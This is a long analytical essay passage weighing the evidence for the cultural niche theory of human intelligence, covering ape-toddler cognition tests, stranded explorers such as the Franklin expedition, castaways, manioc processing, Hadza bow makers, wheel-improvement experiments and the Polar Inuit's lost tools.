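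A third meaning, associated with Joseph Henrich, concerns groups in which know-how is spread across many people and no one has all of it. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018), which Henrich co-wrote, suggests that when brains cannot get any larger because larger heads make birth too difficult, a society's knowledge can still grow if different people know different things. *The origins of human cumulative culture* also emphasizes collective intelligence. It argues that researchers have now found most of the social skills once thought unique to humans in other species, and that humans have stronger versions because they came to depend on accumulated culture.

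The accumulation claim depends most on know-how stored in groups. Such know-how could be important even if toddlers had no special social skills, and toddlers could have those skills even if human brains had grown for some other reason. The best-known experiment on cultural intelligence tested only toddlers' skills.

### Giving toddlers and apes the same tests

Herrmann and colleagues asked whether young children outperform apes at everything or mainly at dealing with others. They tested 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10 at a care center in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could walk and talk but were years away from school. Each participant did 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. A human experimenter ran every task, usually from across a table behind a clear window or mesh.

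| Task | What the participant had to do | Children (% correct) | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Spatial memory | Remember where rewards are | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Object permanence | Track a reward moved out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Rotation | Track a reward as its tray turns | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Transposition | Track a reward as cups swap places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
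| Relative numbers | Choose the larger amount | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Addition numbers | Choose the larger amount after an addition | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Noise | Find a reward by its rattle | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Shape | Find a reward by the bump it makes | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Tool use | Get a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Tool properties | Choose a tool that will work | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| **Social tasks** | | **74** | **36** | **33** |
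| Social learning | Solve a problem after a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Comprehension | Use a person's cues to find a reward | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Pointing cups | Show a person where a reward is | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Attentional state | Gesture in a way that suits where a person is looking | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| Gaze following | Look where a person is looking | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Intentions | Work out what a person is trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

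Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but children did about twice as well as either ape species on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues saw this as strong support for early social specialization and no support for general intelligence as the explanation.

The tie between children and chimpanzees on physical tasks depends heavily on one task, though. The children did better on three of the four causality tasks, and the chimpanzees caught up on the fourth, tool use, which consisted of a single trial. Without that trial, the children would average about 80 percent on causality and the chimpanzees about 63. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may be distinctive in understanding hidden causes of all kinds, with other people's thoughts as a special case. That would fit the cognitive niche theory at least as well as the cultural one. Pinker's theory also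 includes evolved social skills, so the experiment is evidence against general intelligence as the explanation, but not against his theory.

About half of the social gap comes from the social-learning task. Without it, the children would average 68 percent and the chimpanzees 49. The researchers later explained that their apes often preferred to solve problems their own way, while the children followed the method they had seen. A low score might therefore reflect preference more than inability. Tomasello (2018), who took part in the experiment, writes that later research has softened the claim that children imitate the actions they see while chimpanzees only try to get the same result.

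The tests may also be too crude to reveal differences in intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 13 macaques and 5 baboons. These monkeys have much smaller brains than apes, but their results were broadly similar. Chimpanzees beat macaques at spatial understanding and tool use but at none of the social tasks. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted the tests for eight ravens and found that they performed much like adult apes except on the spatial tasks. If ravens, macaques and chimpanzees get similar scores, the tie between toddlers and chimpanzees is weak evidence that toddlers and chimpanzees reason equally well.

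### Were the tests fair to apes?

In *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* (2008), published the year after the experiment, de Waal, Boesch and colleagues objected that the apes had to take social cues from another species. The children also heard spoken instructions and had a parent beside them, who might have accidentally given away answers.

Herrmann and colleagues replied that most of these differences would affect physical and social tasks alike, so they could not explain why the apes fell behind only on the social ones. The experimenter's species might explain it, but where possible the team had chosen social tasks on which earlier studies had found little difference between human and ape partners. The children were also shyer than the apes with unfamiliar people and objects.

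Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, argue more broadly that in nine influential comparisons of apes and children, including the 2007 experiment, the groups differed in much more than species. In that experiment they count differences in surroundings, relevant experience, recruitment, procedure and age. German toddlers have spent their lives with people who point at things. Human babies need about nine months to learn to follow a point to something nearby, and nearly twice as long to follow one to something behind them, so it is unreasonable to expect an ape to learn this in an afternoon.

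Such differences can matter a great deal. In one study, infants saw toys less than two meters away and often pointed at them from where they were, while apes saw food six meters away and always moved closer before gesturing. When Leavens and others offered food to 166 chimpanzees from about as far away as the infants' toys had been, about half gestured without approaching. In another study, Leavens found that two apes raised among people used pointing to find hidden objects about as well as the children did. Two apes is a very small sample, but Leavens and colleagues say every ape raised in unusually close contact with people has learned to point.

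The earlier reply to de Waal and colleagues does not answer this objection. Growing up with people who point would help a child on several of the social tasks but do little to help with tracking a reward under moving cups, which is the pattern Herrmann and colleagues found. Tomasello and Call (2008) had themselves argued, in another exchange, that captive apes may have more skills than wild ones, especially if humans raised them. If a human upbringing improves apes' skills, it probably explains some of the children's lead too. It is unlikely to explain all human abilities, since apes raised with people still do not learn to speak, which Leavens and colleagues accept as a true species difference.

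*Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber et al., 2014) later removed the difference in age by comparing 48 children aged about two to four with chimpanzees and bonobos of similar ages. The children were already ahead on social tasks at two, and their lead grew. Orphaned apes did not score detectably differently from other apes, but all the children had still grown up in human families and almost none of the apes had.

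### What toddlers can show about adults

Children may perform as well as chimpanzees on a test and still surpass them later. In the 2007 experiment, the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them. Wobber and colleagues found that children and apes performed about equally on physical tasks at age two, but by four the children had improved and the apes had not.

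Herrmann and colleagues can explain the children's later lead on physical tasks by saying that the children had used their social skills to learn from the people around them. Someone who believes in general intelligence can say instead that human brains take longer to mature. Children's brains develop while they are acquiring cultural knowledge, so following them from age two to four cannot separate the two explanations. The social lead appears first, as Herrmann and colleagues predict, but that does not prove that it causes the physical one.

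The equal scores of apes and children aged two and a half are therefore very weak evidence of how well adults would reason without culture. The cultural niche requires only that no adult be clever enough to reinvent what a society knows, so adults could still reason better than apes. Comparisons with living apes also cannot date any change in human minds, because our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago, and a difference between the species today could have evolved at any time since. Herrmann and colleagues guess that humans' special social skills came after *Homo erectus* of one to two million years ago, which could still be long before people spread across the planet.

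## Explorers who died where local people lived

Stranded explorers show more directly than toddlers how well adults manage without inherited know-how. These explorers had the same kind of brain as the locals, and they had months or years to learn how to live in places where local people lived well. If intelligence were enough, they should have worked it out, but many died. Boyd and colleagues call this "the lost European explorer experiment" and count it as evidence for their cultural niche view.

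Few people would dispute that the explorers were as clever as the locals. It is less clear whether the land could have fed the explorers at the time, or whether they had a fair chance to learn.

### The Franklin expedition

In May 1845 Sir John Franklin left Britain with two ships and three years' food to look for the Northwest Passage, the sea route around the top of North America. He had already led one disastrous expedition in northern Canada. According to Parks Canada's *Who's who in the Franklin expedition*, 11 of the 19 men on that earlier expedition had died by the time one of his officers arrived with a party of Dene, an Indigenous people of the region, who brought food.

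In September 1846, sea ice trapped the ships at least 20 kilometers from King William Island and did not release them the following summer. By April 1848, 24 of the 129 men were dead. The other 105 set out on foot, dragging boats on sleds. *Finding the dead* (Stenton, 2018) says they planned to walk 400 kilometers to the Back River. None of them got there. *The Final Days of the Franklin Expedition* (Keenleyside, Bertulli and Fricke, 1997) reported cut marks on about a quarter of the remains, which supports Inuit accounts that the men resorted to cannibalism.

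The island is in the territory of the Netsilik, one of the Central Inuit peoples, who have raised families in the region for centuries. They made winter clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and sewed them with needles so fine that the holes they made were narrower than the thread. They lived on the sea ice in snow houses about three meters high. They hung skins inside the walls so that they could warm the room to 10–20 °C while the snow stayed near freezing. Choosing a site took judgment, and *Roald Amundsen on the Inhabitants of the North Magnetic Pole* (Amundsen, 1908) describes people looking for a spot with shelter from the wind, good snow and water nearby.

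In winter they ate mainly seals, which they caught at the breathing holes that seals keep open in the ice. Boyd and colleagues describe the method:

1. The hunters camp where snow covers the ice, because on bare ice the seals would hear their footsteps. Each seal uses several holes, so the hunters work as a team and watch as many as they can.
2. At each hole, a hunter breaks the icy crust with the sharpened bone at the back end of his harpoon and sniffs to check that a seal still uses it.
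3. He feels the shape of the chamber below with a long, curved piece of antler, so that he knows where to aim.
4. He covers most of the hole with snow again and ties a bit of down over the gap that remains.
5. He stands still in the dark, sometimes for hours. When the down moves, he strikes with his whole weight without seeing the seal.
6. The harpoon's head comes off inside the animal but stays tied to a line of braided sinew. He holds on until the seal tires, then hauls it out.

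A hunter who knew all but one of these steps might catch nothing. He would also need the antler, which came from caribou he had to shoot with the driftwood bow.

According to the explorer John Rae's report on Dickens Journals Online, Inuit told him that some families had been killing seals off King William Island one spring when they saw about forty white men hauling a boat southward. The men looked thin, and none spoke the language well enough to be understood. They bought a small seal or part of one. The Inuit who told Rae this had heard the story from others. If it is right, it is better evidence than the general fact that Inuit lived in the area, because it shows that Inuit could get food in the same place and season in which the white men could not.

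### What killed Franklin's men

The archaeologists Park and Stenton, who have studied the remains of the retreat, do not think British ignorance of the Arctic made the disaster inevitable (*Too far from shore*). Six comparable naval expeditions between 1819 and 1855 lost an average of 1.67 percent of their men a year, and the worst lost 2.97 percent. The Royal Navy as a whole lost 1.38 percent a year in the 1830s. Franklin could have expected to lose five to seven men in three years.

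Park and Stenton found one important difference in where the ships spent the winter. The other expeditions wintered close to shore and sent out hunting parties, some of which brought back thousands of pounds of meat and fish. Franklin had orders to find a sheltered harbor too, but his ships spent their second and third winters stuck far out in the ice. Archaeologists have found only one of his expedition's campsites on the nearby coast, so his men probably did little hunting there. For about 21 months they lived almost entirely on stored food.

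Stored food loses thiamine (vitamin B1), and a lack of thiamine causes beriberi, which begins with weakness and pain in the legs. In early 20th-century Newfoundland, poor fishing families who lived on flour, salt meat and tea through the winter often developed it by late spring. Most recovered once they had fresh food. Park and Stenton think beriberi weakened Franklin's crews and then crippled them on the march. They reject the older lead poisoning theory, which Keenleyside and colleagues had supported, because other sailors of the period also had high lead levels and the levels in Franklin's men did not rise during the voyage.

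This makes the case a weaker test of intelligence. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, describes Franklin's men as mostly young and healthy, and says they failed to learn how to survive during a three-year ordeal. But at the end of the second year they reported that all was well. They had food on board and no urgent reason to learn Inuit methods. By the time they needed to live off the land, they were sick and had begun the walk, and there was little game on land to shoot. Boyd, in *Culture*, says two years was not long enough to acquire the necessary knowledge, but the men spent hardly any of that time trying.

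Know-how still matters if the medical explanation is right. Seals lived near the ships, and fresh seal meat could have prevented or cured beriberi, but Park and Stenton say that hunting seals at breathing holes was far beyond the sailors' abilities. The other naval expeditions survived with different inherited know-how, which included preserving food, carrying lemon juice against scurvy and wintering in harbors. Franklin's men died when those methods failed and they had no others to use.

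The party's size also mattered. If one seal feeds 20 hungry men for a day, 105 men would need more than five seals a day, and a skilled hunter might wait hours to catch one. Central Inuit lived in small groups. It isn't clear that 105 of them could have fed themselves while marching together down that coast in April, though they would have known to split up.

### Amundsen's winters among the Netsilik

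The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen reached the same island in 1903 and stayed for two winters. He sought out the Netsilik, and Canadian Geographic reports that they taught his crew to build igloos, dress in loose furs, drive dogs and keep sledge runners sliding in extreme cold. Everyone survived both winters, though one man died of illness in 1906, after the ship had moved farther west. Amundsen completed the Northwest Passage and later used Inuit methods in his race to the South Pole.

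People often tell the two stories together, as if Amundsen's willingness to learn were the only difference.

| | Franklin's survivors, 1848 | Amundsen's crew, 1903 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 105 | 7 |
| Time since leaving home | Almost three years | About three months |
| Base | None after they left the ships | A ship in a harbor on the island |
| Food | Near the end of a three-year supply | Enough to give some away |
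| Transport | Men dragging boats | Dogs and sledges |
| Contact with the Netsilik | Few known meetings, little shared language | Frequent visits over nearly two years |

Amundsen stayed by choice. According to the Fram Museum's *The Gjøa Expedition*, the strait ahead of him was free of ice and he might have sailed through in a single season, but he stopped to take magnetic measurements. The Norwegians also gave the Netsilik food when the Netsilik needed it. With so many differences, we cannot say that learning from the Netsilik kept the crew alive. But within two years, ordinary newcomers did learn skills from local people that they would have struggled to invent, as the cultural niche view predicts.

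### Burke, Wills and King

In 1860 Robert O'Hara Burke and William Wills left Melbourne to cross Australia from south to north. They and two companions came very close to the north coast, but one companion died on the way back. Burke, Wills and the other companion, John King, reached their depot on Cooper Creek in April 1861, hours after the men waiting there had given up and left. Their last camels soon died, and they could not carry enough water to walk out across the desert.

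The Yandruwandha, who lived along the creek, gave the explorers fish and cakes made from nardoo, a water fern with hard spore cases that people grind into flour. Henrich says, in *The Secret of Our Success* and in lecture slides on the case, that the explorers could not hunt effectively or make traps, spears or fish hooks, all of which any local teenager could do. They learned to gather and grind nardoo, but they grew weaker even as they ate a great deal of it.

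Henrich's explanation is that nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys thiamine. Aboriginal cooks ground the nardoo, rinsed it with water and heated it, which would have removed or disabled much of the enzyme. If the explorers ground the nardoo but skipped some of the other steps, they may have developed the same thiamine deficiency that Franklin's men probably got from old stores. They had watched people make the food, but they could not have worked out from its taste or texture which steps mattered.

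Other researchers dispute this explanation. Wills complained of weakness, and weak legs are a symptom of thiamine deficiency, but shortly before he died he also wrote that his arms and legs were nearly skin and bone, which suggests ordinary starvation. Scurvy is another possibility. No doctor in 1861 could have diagnosed thiamine deficiency, because nobody knew thiamine existed. The exact cause is not crucial to the argument about intelligence, because men who could fish as well as the Yandruwandha would have avoided all three conditions.

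Burke had also driven the Yandruwandha away. He was afraid of theft and had King fire a gun to frighten them. Burke and Wills died around the end of June. King went looking for the Yandruwandha, who fed and sheltered him until a search party found him in September.

King's survival is a cleaner comparison than Amundsen's. King was in the same place as Burke and Wills, had eaten the same poor diet and was no better equipped, but he lived once he joined people who knew the country. They mostly gave him food, though, and there is little sign that he could have fed himself if he had left after three months. The case is better evidence of how much local know-how could help a stranger than of how fast a stranger could learn it.

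### Lost in the rainforest

Humans are tropical primates, so a tropical forest seems a fairer test of their ability to survive than cold or drought, which might defeat anyone. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 men across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama, against the advice of the local Cuna people. They were experienced outdoorsmen with plenty of supplies. When their fishhook broke, they could not catch fish, and they failed to make working spears, weirs or canoes. They tried to keep in touch by firing guns, but the forest muffled the shots, while the Cuna used drums, whose deeper sound carries farther through trees. Some of the men poisoned themselves with plants and a toxic toad. Most stayed alive on palm nuts, which damaged their teeth. Six died, and a British survey party with Cuna guides and canoes rescued the rest.

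It is unfair to compare the men with the monkeys that lived well in the same forest, because a howler monkey can climb to the canopy, digest leaves, and has known the area since birth. Strain's party was also lost for only weeks. Still, the men were familiar with fishing with a hook, and they could not make a replacement hook when their lives depended on it.

### Do we only hear about the disasters?

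Writers are more likely to retell a story in which everyone dies than one in which a crew spends an uneventful winter and goes home. Suppose that 100 expeditions get into trouble and 20 of them end in disaster. If historians write about half of the disasters and one in twenty of the others, readers will find 10 disasters and 4 survivals. They might conclude that 71 percent of such expeditions end in disaster, when only 20 percent do.

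The Royal Navy's record shows this bias, since the six expeditions that lost few men are much less famous than Franklin's. But those crews had ships and stores, so their record doesn't tell us how often people survive when they have to live off unfamiliar land. Nobody seems to have compiled a complete list of such cases, so we cannot estimate a survival rate, and the number of grim stories in a book adds little to the argument for cumulative culture.

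A few disasters show that human intelligence does not guarantee survival in a habitable place, but they cannot show that it usually fails. The Polar Inuit are in some ways a better test, because they already knew their country and still went without several useful tools for about 40 years after losing them.

### Castaways who survived

Alexander Selkirk, a Scottish sailor, lived alone on an island off Chile from 1704 to 1709. He had a musket, powder, a hatchet, a knife and a kettle. The climate was mild, and earlier visitors had left goats, which he learned to run down on foot after his powder ran out. His father worked with leather, and Selkirk made clothes from goatskin. He survived with the help of manufactured tools, a craft from home and domestic animals that other people had brought.

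In 1965 six Tongan schoolboys took a boat, lost control of it in a storm and drifted to 'Ata, an uninhabited island south of the main Tongan group. They lived there for about 15 months, made fire by rubbing sticks together and set one boy's broken leg. They were healthy when an Australian captain found them. The boys cooperated well, but they also knew that kind of place because they had grown up in Tonga, where people fish, grow taro and build with local plants. 'Ata had been inhabited until the 1860s, and the boys found chickens, bananas and taro descended from those the islanders had kept.

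Ada Blackjack's case is the hardest of the three to explain away. She was an Iñupiaq woman from Alaska who joined four men on Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, in 1921 to sew their fur clothing. A relief ship failed to reach them. In January 1923 three of the men left across the ice to get help and vanished. The fourth had scurvy and died that June. Blackjack was still alive when a ship arrived in August.

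Ada Blackjack was Inuit, but missionaries had educated her in town, and she had learned little about hunting. On the island she taught herself to trap foxes and shoot birds and seals while nursing a dying man. She could already make warm clothes, one of the most important Arctic skills, and she had rifles, ammunition, steel traps and a stove, so she didn't have to invent hunting tools. Even so, in a few months and mostly without a teacher, she learned enough to stay alive where the men failed.

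These cases suggest that the amount of local knowledge a person needs depends on the habitat and on what they bring. A rifle can replace much of what a seal hunter knows about breathing holes, though somebody else has to know how to make rifles. Settling a place also requires raising children there for generations, which is much harder than surviving for a year or two. The castaways show that individual learning can fill large gaps when people have good tools, but they do not refute Boyd and colleagues, because none of them invented a way of life from nothing.

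### Dependence and origins

These cases are mainly evidence against the simple view that a bright individual can work out whatever a habitat requires. They don't support a claim as strong as "It's not our intelligence," which is how Henrich sums up the lesson in his slides. They show that a clever person may also need inherited knowledge, but a less clever animal could not have learned Netsilik seal hunting even with the best teachers. The cases also don't refute Pinker, whose cognitive niche includes language and shared know-how.

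The explorers' deaths do not rule out that the Inuit developed their techniques by reasoning, with a long series of clever people each solving one small problem. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a discussion of Henrich's book on the subject, argues that no smart Inuit person can have reasoned these techniques out, because then smart Europeans should have been able to do so too. But the two groups faced different problems. Franklin's men would have had to invent the whole system at once, while sick and hungry, whereas an Inuit hunter who already had a working harpoon only had to think of a better one. Jens Reimer was reasoning when he put a rudder on his kayak, even though others had to improve it.

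The first people in the Arctic had no locals to learn from. By Boyd's dates, their ancestors took about 20,000 years, or 800 generations of 25 years, to get from the Horn of Africa to the Arctic Ocean. They could adjust their clothing and hunting gradually as they moved into colder country. An expedition that sails from Britain to the Arctic in one summer skips that process, so its failure cannot show how much of the process was insight and how much was luck or copying.

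Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) reports Henrich's view that the need to store cultural knowledge drove the threefold growth of the human brain over the last two million years, and that the troubles of stranded explorers help show that culture came first. Other evidence may support that order, but comparing Franklin's sailors with the Netsilik cannot, because both groups had large brains and a rich culture. Similarly, the fact that people today would freeze in a northern winter without clothes does not show whether our ancestors lost their fur before or after they started wearing clothes.

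## Whether people understand the techniques they inherit

The Yandruwandha cannot have rinsed and heated nardoo to get rid of thiaminase, because nobody had discovered thiaminase yet. They may have had another reason, or they may have done what their parents did. A technique is causally opaque if its users cannot tell why it works. Opacity is a matter of degree, since a cook might know that a step keeps people healthy without knowing how.

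If people understand their tools, reasoning may have produced those tools. If they don't, the tools may have improved because people copied the versions that worked and dropped the rest, much as natural selection improves bodies without foresight. Ignorance among today's users shows that a technique can survive without understanding, but not that it began that way, because an inventor may have understood something that later users forgot. Few people can explain a microwave oven, for example, but engineers designed it.

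### Manioc

Manioc, also called cassava, is a starchy root that people first domesticated in South America. Bitter varieties contain enough cyanide to make a person violently ill. Smaller doses over a long period can cause goiter and nerve damage. Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success*, describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon prepare it:

1. They scrape and grate the roots and wash the pulp, which separates the liquid from the starch and fiber.
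2. They boil the liquid to make a drink.
3. They leave the starch and fiber to stand for about two days.
4. They bake the result into bread.

The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide at successive stages and found that it fell each time, until almost none was left. The early stages remove most of it, along with the bitterness.

Henrich is most interested in the two days of waiting. A cook who skipped them would serve food that tasted fine and made nobody sick that evening. Any harm would take years to appear and would even then be hard to connect with the bread. Because the full process works, Tukanoans rarely if ever see cyanide poisoning. Henrich concludes that people keep up such practices out of a kind of faith, and that natural selection favored those who trusted tradition over their own judgment.

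Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, accept that the method would be hard for one person to invent, but doubt that maintaining it takes faith. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on manioc, and nearly all of that work goes into the early stages, whose benefits anyone can taste. The waiting takes hardly any effort. When Mercier and Morin emailed Dufour to ask whether the waiting changed the flavor, she replied that it gives the bread a sourdough taste and a more breadlike texture, both of which people prefer, and that people often comment on how well a woman's bread has turned out.

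A Tukanoan cook therefore has an ordinary reason to wait. Mercier and Morin admit, however, that people tend to like the food they grew up with, so the preference might result from the custom. To test this, they suggest giving both kinds of bread to people from other cultures. Culture can create a taste even for something painful. Boyd and colleagues note that infants and other primates dislike chili peppers, yet people in the Americas learned to enjoy them in meat dishes, where the chilies probably killed germs. Whether the preference led to the custom or resulted from it, the cook does not know about the cyanide. Manioc is therefore good evidence that people can use techniques without understanding why they work, but much weaker evidence that they follow them blindly.

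A reader raised another case with Mercier and Morin. In 1981 Hans Rosling, then a district doctor in Mozambique, traced an outbreak of paralysis to cassava. Everyone there knew that the root needed three days of processing, but nobody had heard of anyone being poisoned. After a bad harvest the price rose, and poor farmers sold all their processed cassava, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field. Mercier answered that these sounded like acute symptoms, which people could learn to avoid from experience, whereas Henrich's argument concerns slow harm. That is fair, but these farmers had followed the rule without ever seeing what it prevented, and they broke it when following it meant going hungry.

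### Taboos and needless steps

Many fish and other sea creatures that Fijians eat contain toxins, which are especially dangerous during pregnancy. Taboos forbid pregnant and nursing women to eat the risky species, and Boyd and colleagues report that this reduces fish poisoning. The women agree about which species to avoid but give different reasons. They seem to pass on the list without an explanation, and learn it mainly from women with high standing. The taboos do not simply match the foods that make pregnant women feel sick.

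The fish taboos are a clearer case than manioc, because avoiding a tasty fish doesn't make a meal taste better. But a woman may not really believe an offhand explanation she gives a visiting anthropologist. And even if no one can explain the taboos now, someone may once have noticed that a certain fish made people ill.

Children also copy actions that do nothing, which psychologists call overimitation. In the usual experiment, an adult opens a puzzle box to get a reward and includes some plainly unnecessary steps. Children in both Western and small-scale societies copy those steps, while chimpanzees mostly skip them. Boyd and colleagues think children assume an adult's actions probably matter, even when they cannot see why. This would be a sensible assumption for anyone learning to process manioc, and it suits the way children in many societies learn, from older people who discourage questions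 and seldom explain.

Children might copy for other reasons, such as wanting to please the adult or believing the extra steps are part of a game. Whatever the motive, overimitation would preserve useful steps whose purpose nobody knows. It would preserve useless steps just as well, so something else has to eliminate them.

### What Hadza bow makers know

The Hadza of northern Tanzania hunt with bows. More than 95 percent of the men own one, and boys start making their own at about three. In *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology*, Harris, Boyd and Wood (2021) asked skilled bow makers how bows work and compared their answers with engineering research. They interviewed 64 men aged 15 to 77 in five camps (Arizona State University, *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies*, 2021).

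The men predicted how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise of the shot. One question was whether a stronger pull would make the arrow faster, slower or neither. Another was about brace height, the gap between the string and the inside of the bow. For a given draw, a larger gap shortens the distance over which the string pushes the arrow, so the arrow leaves more slowly. This effect is much harder to guess than that of a stronger pull.

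The bow makers understood only some of these trade-offs, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom more than performance. Harris and colleagues found no sign that a few experts knew much more than everyone else, and no statistical evidence that older men knew more than younger ones. If making and using bows taught people the mechanics, men in their seventies should have known much more than teenagers. However, a modest difference could go undetected in a sample of 64, and someone may feel that a bow is wrong when he handles it without being able to answer a question about it.

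The interviews show that Hadza men can make and pass on excellent bows without fully understanding how they work, but cannot establish what the people who first designed the bow understood.

### The wheel experiment

In a laboratory, researchers can follow a design from its first version. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Boyd and two colleagues published an experiment in which university students in Lille tried to make a wheel roll faster over one meter down a sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could go in any of 12 positions, so there were 12⁴ = 20,736 possible configurations.

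A wheel is easier to spin if its weights are near the axle. It gets a better start if the weights at the top and front are farther out than the others, but moving them out makes the wheel harder to spin, so the fastest wheel balances a good start against ease of spinning.

The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five tries, and each student after the first in a chain could see the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. Afterwards each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference.

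| | First student | Fifth student | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (meters per hour) | 123.6 | 145.7 | About 154 (fastest possible) |
| Understanding (out of 10) | 4.60 | 4.47 | 3.3 (guessing) |

After five students, a typical chain had closed about 70 percent of the gap between the first student's wheel and the best possible one, but the fifth student understood the wheel no better than the first student had.

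In another 14 chains, students could also write a short theory for the next person. The wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, six got one that covered both effects, 32 got one that covered a single effect, and 18 got something irrelevant. Students who inherited a theory about one effect understood that effect better and the other worse, apparently because they stopped trying wheels that would have revealed the other effect. A wrong or partial explanation can therefore be a handicap, though here it did not slow the wheels' improvement.

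Some physical intuition must have guided the students' search, even if it didn't help them much on the test. A chain had only 25 tries in all, and the students favored wheels with their weight toward the top and front, which gives a wheel a good start.

### The technical-reasoning objection

Critics of the experiment emphasize that intuition. François Osiurak and colleagues, who ran their own version in Lyon in 2021, argue that people improve tools through technical reasoning, a largely wordless ability to think about the physical properties of objects and apply what they have learned to new ones. They concluded that understanding does help a chain make faster wheels. They also found that people who worked on the wheel without help from others came to understand it better, while those who did not actively work on it understood it less well.

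Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the wheel experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains, and reported it in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. The wheels again got faster. Scores on the test that asked people to compare ten pairs of wheels rose only slightly and were unrelated to wheel speed. But the researchers also graded people's written theories from 0 to 4, and these grades rose by about 0.4 points with each person up to the fourth in the chain. People who made faster wheels also tended to write better theories. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed, because it asked people to compare wheels after they had practiced building them.

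This is a serious problem for the Lille result, since a test that misses real understanding will also miss any growth in it. The new measure has a weakness too, because participants could read the previous person's theory before writing their own, and some of the improvement may have come from copying good sentences. The link with speed also doesn't show whether understanding or speed came first. A person might build a fast wheel because they understood it, or see a fast wheel and then describe it. Because the Gothenburg chains all passed on theories, we can't tell from them how well people would have done without inherited theories.

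None of the three experiments closely resembles making a tool. In Lille and Gothenburg, participants moved sliders on a computer while an experimenter placed the weights. Högberg and colleagues say that people often didn't notice the real wheel in front of them at first. A bow maker who bends the wood himself gets far more information, but he also has to get hundreds of other features right.

Brain imaging provides more recent support for the critics. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach* (2025) describes activity in brain areas associated with technical reasoning while people watch others make tools or teach toolmaking. This suggests that copying a toolmaker involves thinking about the tool, though the Hadza interviews suggest that some of those thoughts would be wrong.

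### Knowing what things do

A person can know that sharp stones cut and plant fibers bind without knowing why. Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025), in *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, tested how much such knowledge matters. They had 1,243 people combine items on a screen to discover new ones, such as an axe made from a stone and a branch. The items appeared as pictures of real things in half the conditions and as abstract symbols in the other half, with the same hidden recipes in both. People worked alone or in groups of six whose members could see each other's discoveries.

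Groups that saw real objects discovered roughly 70 percent more items than groups that saw symbols. With symbols, people did no better than a program that combined items at random, even when they could learn from each other. The comparison is a slightly unfair test of reasoning, because abstract symbols give even a clever person almost nothing to reason about, but it does undermine models in which inventions are just random changes. Yaman and colleagues add that people get most of their knowledge of real objects from their culture, so inheriting more of it should make them better inventors without any change in their brains.

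### What partial understanding allows

Partial understanding is compatible with the cultural niche. Boyd and colleagues say that learners may pick up some causal knowledge along with a technique, and that this knowledge helps them ignore irrelevant features such as a bow's color. Partial understanding also fits a modest version of the cognitive niche, in which people reason about their tools but don't fully grasp them. The evidence is harder to reconcile with the stronger claim that nobody can pass on or improve a technique without understanding it. Harris, who led the Hadza study, told Arizona State University that the two models should not be treated as mutually exclusive.

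How well people need to understand a technique to improve it may depend on the kind of improvement. In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, Derex describes how the sound holes of the violin and its ancestors changed over centuries from circles to f-shapes, which doubled the power of the air resonance. Lengthening the f-holes later added about 60 percent more. These changes were slow enough that copying errors could explain them, provided that people kept the instruments that sounded stronger, although makers may also have experimented.

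The first bow is harder to explain in this way. A bent branch stores energy, but that is useless until someone adds a string and something to shoot. Derex thinks such steps probably require causal reasoning and a willingness to work toward a distant goal. *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies* goes further, arguing that bow hunting itself requires people to understand stored energy. The Hadza results do not contradict this, because a man can know that a bent bow pushes an arrow and still be wrong about brace height.

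Understanding should also matter more when people move. O'Madagain and Tomasello point out that someone who copies a method without knowing the reason for it will succeed only while conditions stay the same. People who left the tropics kept running out of familiar materials, and a bow maker with only driftwood needs some idea of which parts of the old design he can change.

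## Group size and the loss of technology

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland forgot how to make kayaks, bows and leisters (three-pronged fishing spears), though they remembered the tools themselves long afterwards. Boyd and colleagues think that an epidemic in the 1820s killed the older people who had the skills, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found that the Polar Inuit could not hunt caribou, could hunt seals for only part of the year and had no efficient way to catch the fish in their streams. In about 1862 some Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools immediately, and their population, which had been shrinking, began to grow.

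Decades later, Polar Inuit kayaks were still broad like those of Baffin Island, not slim like those of West Greenland, so people had evidently learned the design from the newcomers. Intelligence cannot have fallen and recovered within 40 years, and the quick adoption suggests that the tools would have been useful all along. However, the group lost its experts and its examples of the tools at once, so the case is much better evidence of what happens when teaching stops than of whether small groups lose skills gradually.

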